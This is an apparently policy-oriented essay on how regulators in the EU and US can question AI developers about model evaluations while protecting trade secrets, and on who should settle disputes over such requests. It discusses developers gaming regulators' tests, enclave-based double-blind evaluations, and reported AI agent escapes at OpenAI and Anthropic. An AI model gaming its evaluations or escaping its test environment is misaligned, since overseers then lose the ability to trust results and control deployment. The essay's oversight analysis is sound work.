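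Some companies try to extend the protection to facts anyway. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. A rejected applicant asked for the company's internal checks for bias. Workday replied that the checks were privileged because its in-house lawyers had directed them, and that even the underlying data was privileged because lawyers had chosen which fields to include. The court asked for further arguments. If it accepted Workday's position, an American developer might have a lawyer commission its most sensitive evaluations and then decline to discuss the results.

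The same case shows how information that one firm holds for another can become unobtainable. Workday said that the employers owned the records of who had applied for jobs, and the employers sent the applicant back to Workday, which stored the records on its servers. A regulator could face the same problem if a contractor graded a developer's tests, and would do best to send its demand to both companies.

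Personal data is often easier to handle, because a company can remove names. OpenAI cited its users' privacy when newspapers suing it for copyright infringement asked for records of ChatGPT's output. In December 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised records.

### What European officials may pass on

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers. They must store the data securely and delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate secrecy.

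A developer can therefore object that a question is unnecessary, but it can't refuse to answer a necessary question on the grounds that the answer is secret. The European Commission must also check outside experts' security procedures before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets.

Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, Article 9 of its implementing regulation adds more detailed rules. The Commission may not disclose business secrets unless the Act or the rules on access to its file allow this. It can make a company mark which parts of its documents and statements are secret, and say whose secrets they are. It can also set a deadline for the company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what each redaction hides. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

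These rules discourage companies from marking everything confidential, because someone has to justify each marking. They could apply to speech as well as documents, since Article 9 mentions statements. If an engineer described a fine-tuning method in a recorded meeting, her company would then have to mark that passage of the record confidential.

A developer that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, but some of that evidence may be another company's secret. Article 8 of the regulation addresses this conflict. Suppose the Commission accuses one developer of weak elicitation and describes a rival's better methods as evidence. The accused developer receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with the rival's secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the file without redactions, either electronically or at the Commission's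 premises. The developer must name them in advance, and they may not tell it what they read. They cannot see the Commission's internal documents. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold or redact a company's document if disclosure would do more harm than good.

This protects documents better than it protects knowledge. A technical expert who has studied a rival's methods can't forget them, and few people have the right expertise, so she may well work for another developer later. The regulation doesn't forbid her from joining the accused company or one of its competitors, but if she does so during the investigation or in the three years after it, she must tell the Commission and assure it that she no longer has access to the documents.

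A company that volunteers information for such proceedings also agrees that others may see it under Article 8. Its lawyers should explain this to the evaluation team before anyone speaks freely in a meeting with the AI Office.

### What American officials may pass on

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act covers CAISI and FTC staff, but it doesn't entitle a company to withhold anything from them. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Act itself, although they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully.

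Members of the public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, which Protect Democracy used to seek the unpublished US testing framework. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Much of what an engineer might tell CAISI about elicitation would probably qualify. But agencies can't use this exemption to withhold information from Congress, so a developer can't be sure that a Senate committee will never read what it tells CAISI.

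The government may also have to pay for breaking a promise of secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide manufacturer objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish its safety data and use the data when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. Whether it did depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could have a claim for data it submitted in those years. It had no claim for data it submitted later, because the law then provided for disclosure and Monsanto had accepted this in exchange for permission to sell its products.

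Legislators who want to publish what evaluation staff tell a regulator should therefore say so before any questioning begins. Even then, AI developers might have a better claim than Monsanto, because they don't need permission to sell their models and so receive nothing in exchange for the information. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish the lists. Both disputes were about disclosure to other people, and a regulator that keeps the answers to itself raises much less difficulty.

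### Secrecy claims in court

Exchanges between companies and regulators are mostly confidential, so secrecy claims are easier to study in lawsuits. Cen and colleagues looked at disputes over evidence about AI and older automated systems. They started with cases they already knew and others from a legal casebook and news reports, then followed citations to more cases and searched with AI research tools. Their table has 13 entries, some of which cover several lawsuits. They coded each entry for ten features, such as whether someone claimed that information was proprietary, called a request too burdensome, or said the software had only advised a human decision-maker.

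The researchers recorded a claim of proprietary information in about nine of the 13 entries. They picked cases in which access to evidence was a problem, so this share doesn't show how common such claims are. The category also covers more than trade secrets, including Workday's claim of legal privilege and a publisher's copyright in a questionnaire.

Courts have differed on whether a formula can be kept secret from the people it affects. In Idaho, people with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets. The court rejected an objection from the questionnaire's publisher, and they obtained the formula, its training data and the questionnaire. They also asked for records of accuracy tests and learned that the state had never done any. In Wisconsin, a court allowed judges to consider a secret formula's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, as long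 as the estimate came with a written warning about its limits.

Houston's school district used secret software to score its teachers and dismissed some partly because of their scores. The teachers' expert saw some of the source code under a court order but still couldn't reproduce a single score, because each depended on the data of every other teacher. The judge let the software company keep its secrets and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy. The district then agreed to stop dismissing teachers over scores that nobody could verify. A regulator could likewise let a developer keep its secret but refuse to rely on the test result that depends on it.

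Cen and colleagues counted 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. They often reasoned that published descriptions and validation studies were enough, although in one case the program's developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 studies. The three courts that ordered disclosure had heard about errors in similar software. An audit of one such program had found that the code left out some of the DNA data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. Nobody could have discovered the omission from the description of the method.

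The paper calls the underlying problem the "privatization of proof". A person has to explain why she needs information before she can see it, but only the company has the facts she would need to do so. An official may face the same difficulty with discarded runs, which don't show up in a summary score.

But these cases are limited evidence about regulators. Someone who sues a company may be a competitor or want money, and usually has to show a court that each request is relevant and proportionate. A regulator has its own legal powers and a duty of secrecy, so a company has less reason to fear giving it information. The cases also leave out disputes where the person gave up or the company cooperated, and none concerned a dangerous-capability test. They are more useful as a record of the arguments companies make and how particular restrictions work in practice.

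### Secrets the regulator keeps from the developer

A regulator may need to keep secrets from a developer too. An official who asks whether a team tested its model on a particular toxin reveals what worries her. The company could then train the model to refuse questions about that toxin, and the model would pass the regulator's own test while remaining just as helpful with other poisons.

Bucknall and colleagues describe this as a mutual privacy problem, meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide. An evaluator's test questions may be hazardous, and if they get into a model's training data, even by accident, a high score no longer proves much. A developer that knows exactly what an evaluator measures can also raise the score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions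 test from signs such as steering wheel position and air pressure. The cars polluted more outside the test. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model itself.

Outside testers usually send their questions through an interface that the developer hosts, so the developer could read them. Even if the developer promises not to keep the questions, the tester can't easily check. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging, but this helps only if the developer obeys.

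Confidential computing could remove some of this need for trust. It processes data inside an isolated area of a computer's hardware that the rest of the system can't read (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues used such an area, called a secure enclave, to hide a test from a model's owner and the model from the testers.

Their method uses a processor with secret numbers built in at the factory. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer and the evaluator each compare this with the fingerprint they expect, which they can work out by building most of the software from public code. The developer sends in the model's weights, and the evaluator sends in its questions, only if the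 fingerprints match. Both sides must approve the code that will run. If one side wants to hide part of its code, that part may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. After the code runs, the evaluator receives the overall scores and the enclave shuts down.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. One test used private questions from the industry group MLCommons, and another used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. They believe they were the first to do this with one organisation's proprietary model of this class and another's closed test. An earlier trial with Anthropic and Britain's AISI had used five rows of data and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

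Both sides still have to trust the processor's manufacturer and assume that it won't collude with the cloud company. In the trial, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended heavily on the manufacturer's honesty. A regulator would do better to use a cloud company with no interest in the result. The regulator would also need to confirm that the weights in the enclave belong to the model that customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify which model a test ran on and reveal only the final result to each side.

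But the final result is often what an official most needs explained. A score of 55% from an enclave doesn't show whether the model refused some questions or a tool crashed. The official would have to ask the developer's engineers how the model normally behaves, without telling them what was in the test. She could run her hidden tests before the interviews, then start with broad questions, such as which toxins the team had considered, and ask about specific toxins later.

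Some people object that hiding tests from the developer makes the tests worse. After an early audit by METR's team, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide much of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Interviews are a good way to do this because staff can explain how they get the best performance out of a model without knowing how the regulator will use that information.

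### Ways to question staff without spreading secrets

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't hand over its source code might offer its internal test results and a supervised trial instead. They propose that judges take the ratio of a request's benefit to its risk to the company, and compare it with the ratio for the least access that would let someone reproduce the basic claim. The company may then suggest an alternative that serves the same purpose equally well. Business secrecy counts as a risk but isn't an automatic exemption. The calculation is less precise than ratios suggest, since nobody can reliably quantify the value of knowing how a team graded refusals. But the rule about alternatives would suit a regulator, which could accept a more private arrangement whenever it could still get its question answered.

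The simplest arrangement is for officials to read documents on the developer's premises. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends document rooms, escorts and a record of which files each visitor opened. These measures make it hard to take copies away. Reading on site also lets an official ask an engineer about a page while both are looking at it, but she can't easily compare the page with another company's or run a new analysis she thinks of after leaving. Strict conditions can also make a visit useless. In one TrueAllele case, the company offered to show its source code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance. The defence's expert could take only handwritten notes, and would have had to accept a $1 million penalty for any breach. The court found that nobody could do a proper review on those terms. At a minimum, an official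 should be able to bring a colleague, use an offline computer and keep her notes.

A regulator can send people with security clearances to ask about hazardous or classified details. They could ask a virologist which step in making a pathogen the model got right, though most officials should probably not hear the answer. It is then hard for them to explain their conclusion to colleagues who can't see the evidence. Few people have both a clearance and experience of testing AI models, and a clearance from one government doesn't automatically give access to another's secrets.

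Under tiered disclosure, a regulator starts with a little information and asks for more if necessary. *Expanding External Access* sets out three levels of disclosure for a developer's internal evaluations. At the lowest, the company only makes brief statements about its test runs. At the next, it describes its methods, sample sizes and the uncertainty of its results, and at the highest it provides full reports and transcripts. The developer can keep secret whatever the regulator turns out not to need. However, a problem in the transcripts may not show in the summary, in which case the regulator would have no reason to ask for the next level. A few full spot checks, like the FDA's visits to trial sites, would reduce this risk.

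An engineer can also answer aloud while the official takes no copies. This suits questions about judgment, such as why the team stopped trying new prompts, and it leaves no document for a hacker to steal. But the official has only her memory and notes, and can't show later that an answer was false. She could ask the company to confirm in writing only the few points her conclusion depends on, as American nuclear regulators do.

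Finally, the developer can run the regulator's query on its own data and return only the answer. An official could ask for the number of runs in each evaluation, the number discarded and the average score of each group, without seeing any hazardous transcripts. She would still not know whether the logs were complete or whether the query had missed something. In the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, the two sides agreed to search the training data for web addresses and matching sequences of six words, although the newspapers pointed out that this would miss paraphrased articles. Before that, the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching on computers that OpenAI provided, and then OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the file names and folders, so the newspapers couldn't rely on it. OpenAI blamed the way the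 newspapers had used the machine. A regulator should keep its own copy of every query and result, and have one of its staff watch the query run.

### Real risks and convenient ones

Regulators sometimes fail to protect confidential information. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency, and documents about a Covid vaccine later appeared online. In 2025 the OCC, a US bank regulator, disclosed that hackers had read its officials' emails, which contained sensitive information about banks. An AI regulator that stored elicitation methods and bioweapons tests from several developers would be an even more attractive target. *Expanding External Access* adds that evaluators who visit several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. The paper considers leaks unlikely and says ordinary safeguards would probably be enough, but it bases this mainly on practice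 in other industries.

Secrecy can also hide bad work. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and the state's auditor later found that 93% of more than 22,000 accusations involved no fraud. When some of the victims sued, the contractors who had built the system claimed that its rules were trade secrets, but the court ordered them to produce the rules. The contractors may have sincerely wanted to protect their software from competitors, but accepting their claim would still have hidden the cause of the errors.

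Officials can therefore assess a claim of secrecy without working out the company's motives. They can ask what harm would follow if one named official learned the answer, and whether any of the arrangements above would prevent it. A developer with a real secret can usually say which detail matters and suggest a safer way to discuss the rest. A developer that rejects every arrangement, or calls an entire evaluation confidential when only the prompts are sensitive, has a much weaker claim, though someone still has to rule on it.

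The regulator can make honest secrecy claims easier to handle by collecting less information. For most questions about discarded runs or stopping rules, it needs only counts, dates and reasons, which would be worth little to a thief. It could also agree with the developer on a date when protection for an ordinary trade secret ends, perhaps two years after the model's release, so that outsiders can eventually check the regulator's work. Details of how to make a weapon would need to stay secret for much longer.

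## Who decides when a regulator and a developer disagree?

If a developer thinks an official has no right to ask a question, nobody outside the regulator can settle the dispute quickly. A court can usually settle it eventually, but perhaps only after the developer has replaced the model. The process lacks a neutral adjudicator, a person or body independent of both sides who can rule on whether the developer must answer, as a judge does in a lawsuit.

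### What a judge does when lawyers question an expert

In an American lawsuit, lawyers usually question the other side's expert before the trial, in a deposition (recorded testimony under oath), and again in court. At the trial, the judge rules on each objection within seconds. No judge attends the deposition, so the expert normally answers despite the objection, and the judge decides later whether anyone may use the answer. A lawyer may tell the expert not to answer for only three reasons: to protect a privilege, such as confidential legal advice, to enforce a limit the judge has already set, or to ask the judge to stop abusive questioning.

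The judge also controls who sees the evidence behind an expert's opinion. An expert hired for a case must disclose the facts and data she considered. If some of that material is secret, the judge can read it privately and then issue a protective order, which might let the other side's outside experts see it but keep it from that side's managers. If a company disobeys an order to hand over evidence, the judge can treat the disputed fact as proved against it.

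Federal judges can also appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides may question, but they seldom do. In a survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of the federal judges who responded had ever appointed one.

When the AI Office questions a developer, its own officials decide which questions are relevant. A developer that disagrees can only refuse to answer and risk a fine. The Commission also decides who else may see the answers. It can appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf, but they don't settle disputes.

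### One dispute under four arrangements

Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 30% of runs on a laboratory troubleshooting test, below the 35% threshold for extra safeguards. The team carried out 300 runs, discarded 60, and counted 72 successes in the remaining 240. A regulator asks for the 60 discarded runs and the instructions the team gave the model that graded the answers. The developer objects that the discarded runs are irrelevant because a tool crashed during them, and that the grading instructions are secret and contain dangerous answers.

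The request seems reasonable, because the score over all 300 runs would reach 35% if at least 33 of the discarded runs were successes. What happens next depends on who made the request.

If the regulator had already sued the developer in a US federal court, the developer would normally have 30 days to hand over the material or object. The two sides would have to try to agree before the regulator could ask for an order. A magistrate judge, who handles much of the preparation for trial, would usually decide, and the developer could ask the main judge to review the decision. In the newspapers' case against OpenAI, the magistrate judge ordered the company to produce its ChatGPT records in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December, and the main judge upheld the order in January 2026. A judge would probably order the developer to produce the discarded runs and let a few named experts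 read the grading instructions.

A developer that receives an FTC demand must first meet with FTC staff within 14 days, unless staff excuse it from meeting or extend the deadline by up to 30 days. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023) requires the developer to bring people who know enough to resolve the issues, such as someone familiar with its records. An engineer might therefore explain how the team stored its logs, even though the meeting is about compliance. If the developer and staff can't agree, the developer can petition the agency to change or withdraw the demand.

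A developer that wants to challenge an FTC demand must normally file a petition within 20 days of the demand, or by the deadline for answering if that is sooner. The FTC's own commissioners rule on the petition. According to vLex's *Revisions to Rules of Practice*, they have 40 days to do so, but if they miss that deadline the petition is neither granted nor denied. About two months may therefore pass before they rule, and the developer can withhold whatever it has challenged in the meantime.

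The FTC can't punish a developer that still refuses. Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b–1, it has to ask a federal district court for an order, which the developer can appeal. The same is true for oral testimony, because an FTC employee presides rather than a judge. Going to court could add many months, but the developer would probably lose. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that courts should enforce such a demand if the agency has authority to investigate, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. The discarded runs would easily qualify if the FTC was investigating what the developer had told customers about the model's safety.

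The FTC's current investigation may test this procedure. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Unless extended, the deadline for challenging the first demands passed no later than 3 November. By 4 November, the FTC had announced no court action, and OpenAI had said it would cooperate. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had told Reuters in September that logs showed the AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. A judge would normally avoid commenting on the evidence in public, though Ferguson's comments don't mean he would rule unfairly on a petition about documents.

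In the EU, the European Commission sets the deadline for answering and may extend it if the developer gives good reasons in time. Its implementing regulation provides no way to take an objection to anyone else. If the developer refuses to hand over the discarded runs, the Commission can start proceedings that could lead to a fine for not answering, and send preliminary findings. Article 7 then lets the developer reply in writing, in at most 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, so the engineer who saw the tool crash can give her account only on paper.

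Article 9(6) covers a different disagreement, in which the developer has handed over its grading instructions and the Commission wants to disclose them to someone else during proceedings. The Commission can do this if it decides that they aren't confidential or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The developer has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision and disclose the instructions a week or more after notifying the developer. The process could take little more than two weeks, and the developer would need an emergency court order to stop it.

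EU courts can review the Commission's decisions, but slowly. In May 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook to hand over internal documents that matched certain search terms, and Facebook sued that July. In October the president of the General Court, the EU's lower court, issued a temporary order that let officials examine sensitive personal documents only in a virtual data room with Facebook's lawyers present. Facebook lost the case in May 2023. In another competition case, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's March 2011 demands for information from cement companies because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it suspected. That judgment came in March 2016, after the Commission had closed its investigation.

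The Commission's demand stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. It is unclear whether a developer could challenge a request under the AI Act immediately or only after a fine. In competition law, companies can challenge a formal decision demanding information but not a simple request, and no court has yet decided how this distinction applies to the AI Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January, so courts may soon have to consider such questions.

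**Under a voluntary agreement**, the developer can refuse. CAISI or AISI could then ask for something less revealing, such as the number of successes among the 60 discarded runs, and the developer might well agree, since that number would reveal no dangerous answers. If it refused that too, the testers could only treat the 30% score with suspicion. This is by far the quickest arrangement, and the only one in which the developer can withhold the runs indefinitely without breaking any law.

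### Must the developer answer, or was the evaluation sound?

The dispute over the discarded runs raises two questions. The first is whether the developer has to hand them over, which depends on the regulator's powers, the relevance of the request and any privilege. Judges routinely decide such questions. The second is whether the team was right to discard the runs, which most judges would struggle to decide.

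One current disagreement in the EU is about what the law covers. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models that a developer is still testing, which would cast doubt on the Commission's right to ask about OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The developers could cite the Act's research exemption, and the Commission could cite the duty of providers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as use. A court can settle this by interpreting the law, without knowing how the agents escaped.

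Suppose the regulator obtains the 60 runs and finds that 40 succeeded. The team explains that the crash had left part of the answer key visible, so the model could have copied the answers. The regulator suspects that the model solved many of the tasks by itself. To decide who is right, someone who understands both the software and the laboratory work has to read the transcripts, and two qualified people could still disagree.

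Courts often avoid deciding such disputes directly. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the US Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. EU courts also give the Commission considerable latitude in complex technical assessments, but they check that its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusions. A court might therefore uphold the regulator's view of the discarded runs without finding that it was correct.

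A technical adjudicator could more usefully have the tool repaired and the 60 runs repeated. If the model succeeded in 12 of them, the overall score would be 28%, and if it succeeded in 36, it would be 36%. Repeating the runs would probably take less time than arguing about them, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement about whether the whole test resembled real laboratory work.

A developer may also combine the two disagreements by arguing that it needn't produce the runs because the team was right to discard them. An adjudicator who accepted this argument would have to judge the evaluation before seeing the evidence. It would be better to ask only whether the runs could plausibly change the conclusion. In this example they could, so the developer should hand them over and make its argument about the crash afterwards.

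### Possible neutral bodies

Several existing bodies do some of this work in other fields.

| Body | Independence | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU hearing officer in competition cases | Inside the Commission, but outside the investigating department | Law and procedure | Fast enough to use during an investigation |
| Court-appointed expert or special master | Good, if neither side has employed them | Chosen to suit the dispute | Weeks or months for documents; up to years for science |
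| US nuclear licensing board | Employed by the regulator, but separate from its reviewers | Usually one lawyer and two technical members | Often years |
| Drug regulators' scientific appeals | Inside the agency | High | About one to four months |
| The AI Act's scientific panel | Independent of developers, but advises the Commission | High | Unknown |
| US workplace-safety review commission | Separate from the regulator | Law and workplace safety | Depends on having enough members |

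The easiest option for the EU to copy would be the hearing officer used in its competition cases, who reports to the competition commissioner and not to the department running the investigation. When a company objects to the disclosure of its secrets, the procedure is much like the one in Article 9(6), except that the hearing officer decides. The officer can also extend the deadline for answering a formal demand, and can make recommendations on whether a document is privileged or whether a question would force a company to admit wrongdoing. But a hearing officer works for the Commission, and would need technical advice to judge whether 60 discarded runs could matter.

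Court-appointed experts can be more independent, but they can take years to answer a scientific question. In 1996 an American judge appointed four scientists to advise on thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. About two years later, they reported that the evidence didn't show that implants caused the diseases in question. Disputes over documents are simpler, and judges sometimes give them to a special master, an outside person who does part of a judge's work. The judge in Waymo's 2017 lawsuit against Uber over self-driving car secrets appointed one to supervise the exchange of evidence. A special master with a technical assistant could probably rule on the discarded runs within a few weeks.

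However, it would be hard to find people who know enough about AI evaluations and have no ties to either side. METR would be an obvious source of experts, but both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to analyse incidents, and Infobae reports that the FTC's inquiry also covers METR. An academic who has never worked with a developer would be more independent, but might not have worked on a large evaluation.

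Nuclear licensing boards show that a mixed panel of lawyers and scientists can decide a technical safety dispute. When a company wanted to store used nuclear fuel in Utah, the state objected that an F-16 from a nearby air base might crash into the site. In 2003 a board found that the yearly chance of a crash exceeded the limit of one in a million. The company then presented evidence that most crashes wouldn't release radiation, and in 2005 the board ruled in its favour by two votes to one. The board had an agreed limit to apply, which an AI adjudicator often wouldn't have. Two years would also be far too long to wait for a ruling on an AI model.

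Drug regulators handle scientific disagreements faster. An American drug company can appeal to a more senior FDA official, who normally aims to answer within 30 days. In the EU, a company can ask the European Medicines Agency's committee to re-examine its opinion, with different experts leading the review. The committee opposed approval of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, in July 2024, but after re-examining the evidence it supported approval for a narrower group of patients that November. These appeals are quick partly because the company has already submitted its data. They would therefore suit disputes about whether an evaluation was sound better than disputes about whether a developer must hand over its evaluation runs. The agency also decides these appeals itself, and it may be reluctant to contradict its own staff.

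The AI Act's scientific panel has the expertise to judge these disputes, but it already advises the regulator. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers. According to Punto Informatico, the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent requests for information. If a developer objected to one of those requests, the panel would be judging a demand it had recommended. Members the European Commission had appointed to evaluate a model would face a similar conflict. Members who had neither advised on the request nor evaluated the model could hear the dispute, but the Commission would need clear rules to keep these roles separate.

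American workplace-safety law separates inspecting from judging more cleanly. An employer that contests a penalty goes before a judge from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an agency independent of the one that inspected the workplace. According to the commission, the judge can examine a privilege claim without releasing the material and set terms to protect it. If the judge rejects the claim, the employer is entitled to have the material sealed from the public while it seeks review. An adjudicator of AI disputes could follow almost the same procedure for grading instructions. But governments can easily neglect a separate agency. From April 2023, the commission went more than two years without enough members to decide appeals.

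### CAISSI's independence

An American adjudicator would need technical advice, and CAISSI's staff have tested more unreleased models than almost anyone else in the US government. But their independence is in doubt. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

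This followed several months of increasing White House control. In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the President's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary.

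Much of this comes from unnamed officials, and none of it shows that the White House has changed a test result. But an adjudicator's technical adviser has to look fair to both sides, even if the government may have good reasons to keep its cybersecurity work under close control. In April the White House made the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, resign within days, and some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. If CAISSI advised on whether Anthropic had to answer an FTC question, Anthropic would have reason to distrust the advice, and a rival might suspect favouritism if relations later improved.

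An adjudicator could reduce the problem by publishing any technical advice it received, with secrets removed, and letting both sides reply to it. It could also choose advisers from universities or federally funded research centres, although those institutions may depend on government money too.

### Would an adjudicator only add delay?

One argument against creating an adjudicator is that companies generally answer regulators' questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies answered the AI Office's first safety requests, and that the office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about their incidents in early November. If KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* is right that their replies arrived on 24 November, the two companies answered in less than three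 weeks, and an adjudicator would have had nothing to do. But the requests may have been easy to answer. In November the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, and a company would find it harder to hand over its grading instructions.

An adjudicator could also give developers a new way to stall. If each ruling took two weeks, a developer could delay the last answer by three months by contesting six questions one after another. Defenders of the present system would rather let officials get their answers first and have courts correct any abuse afterward. Judges can set lasting limits this way, as they did for the cement companies, without interrupting every investigation.

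A late judgment can't undo some kinds of harm. If the Commission wrongly shows a developer's methods to a rival's experts, annulling the decision three years later won't make them secret again. Delay also hurts a regulator that has to sue for an answer, because the public may be using the model throughout the case. Later review works better for fines, which a court can order the Commission to repay.

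Strict rules could prevent most of the delay. A developer should have to raise all its objections to a set of questions at once and give the disputed material to the adjudicator immediately, so that it gains little by waiting. If the adjudicator didn't rule within ten working days, the developer would have to answer, but the regulator could not show the answer to anyone else until the ruling. If a model was already causing serious harm, the developer should have to answer first and argue its objections afterwards.

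The regulator could also discourage refusal by assuming the worst about missing evidence, as a judge sometimes can. In the worked example, counting all 60 discarded runs as successes would raise the score to 44%, well above the threshold. If the team discarded them because a tool had crashed, the developer would have a reason to produce the logs. This approach needs no adjudicator, but it works only where the law lets the regulator act on the assumption, for instance by requiring safeguards. The Commission could not fine the developer without evidence that it had broken the law.

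An adjudicator would also hear only the disputes that somebody brought, and developers will complain when officials ask too much but not when they ask too little. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that regulators tend to drift towards the priorities of the companies they oversee unless the public can challenge them too, usually through the courts. They also find that people harmed by automated systems often struggle to show a court that they have a right to sue, and lack the documents they need. An adjudicator who published the disputed questions and the reasons for each ruling would at least let outsiders see what officials had and had not asked.
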